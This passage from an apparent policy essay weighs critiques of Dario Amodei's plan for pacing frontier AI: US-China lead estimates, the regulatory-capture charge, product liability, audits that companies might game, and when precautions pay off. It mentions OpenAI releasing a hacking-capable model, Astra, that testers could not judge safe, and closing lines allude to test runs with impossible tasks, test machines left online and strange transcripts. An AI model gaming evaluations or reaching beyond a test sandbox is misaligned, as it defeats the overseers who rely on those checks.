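The lead over China may be less fragile than that suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies hold new models back for longer, Chinese companies also have to wait longer to learn from them. Restricting how much computing power American companies use would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it. If these estimates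 are right, waiting periods could be longer than Amodei proposes, though not the many years Lifland wants.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, for example by making it harder for new competitors to enter. There is some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the essay appeared, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of publication. Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that nobody outside the company can check either the original starting date or the new one.

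The plan's details fit the charge less well. The rules would apply only to the leading developers, and a waiting period would most hold back whichever company is ahead, which is currently Anthropic by some measures. Amodei also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules and companies to stay liable for harm even if they followed the law. A company mainly interested in protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite. But a new company that reached the frontier would face the same requirements with fewer staff to meet them, so the rules could still favour the incumbents.

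Sacks had replied to the September essay too, and *ModelTalk* considered whether product liability could work instead. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it applies only after the harm, and only if there is someone left to sue and enough money to pay. It is also hard for a company to be careful if its competitors aren't. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its model Astra was so good at hacking. Testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

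A more serious worry is that companies could satisfy the rules too easily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports audits and independent risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write requirements an unwilling company couldn't game. He also thinks evaluators inside the companies are getting less than the employee-like access they were promised, because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

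### If agents disappoint

All of these precautions have downsides, and agents may improve more slowly than feared. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027, or if it assumes they won't. *ModelTalk* also discussed how an 18-month pause would delay cancer treatments, which would be a real harm even if the agents would have turned out to be harmless.

Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on how bad it would be to have it late. If preparing it early costs C, and lacking it when agents beat the forecast costs H, early preparation is worthwhile when the chance that agents beat the forecast is greater than C/H. For example, spending $50 million early to prevent a $1 billion loss is worthwhile if that chance is above 5%. In January, Cotra, whose forecasts were among the most careful available, gave a 20% chance to the kind of result that agents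 seem to have reached by November.

Precautions tied to gains in ability are less of a burden when progress is slow. If agents' time horizons started doubling only every 14 months, a company that ran its full tests after every 50% gain would run them about every eight months instead of every two, and waiting periods would rarely apply. A fixed pause delays work by the same amount whether or not agents improve, so justifying one takes more confidence that progress will be fast, or that the harm would be very large, than justifying conditional rules.

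Some precautions are worth taking no matter when agents will be able to do a month of work. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks from its test, and Anthropic could have checked that its test machines were offline. Both could have shown the first strange transcripts to someone with the authority to stop the run.
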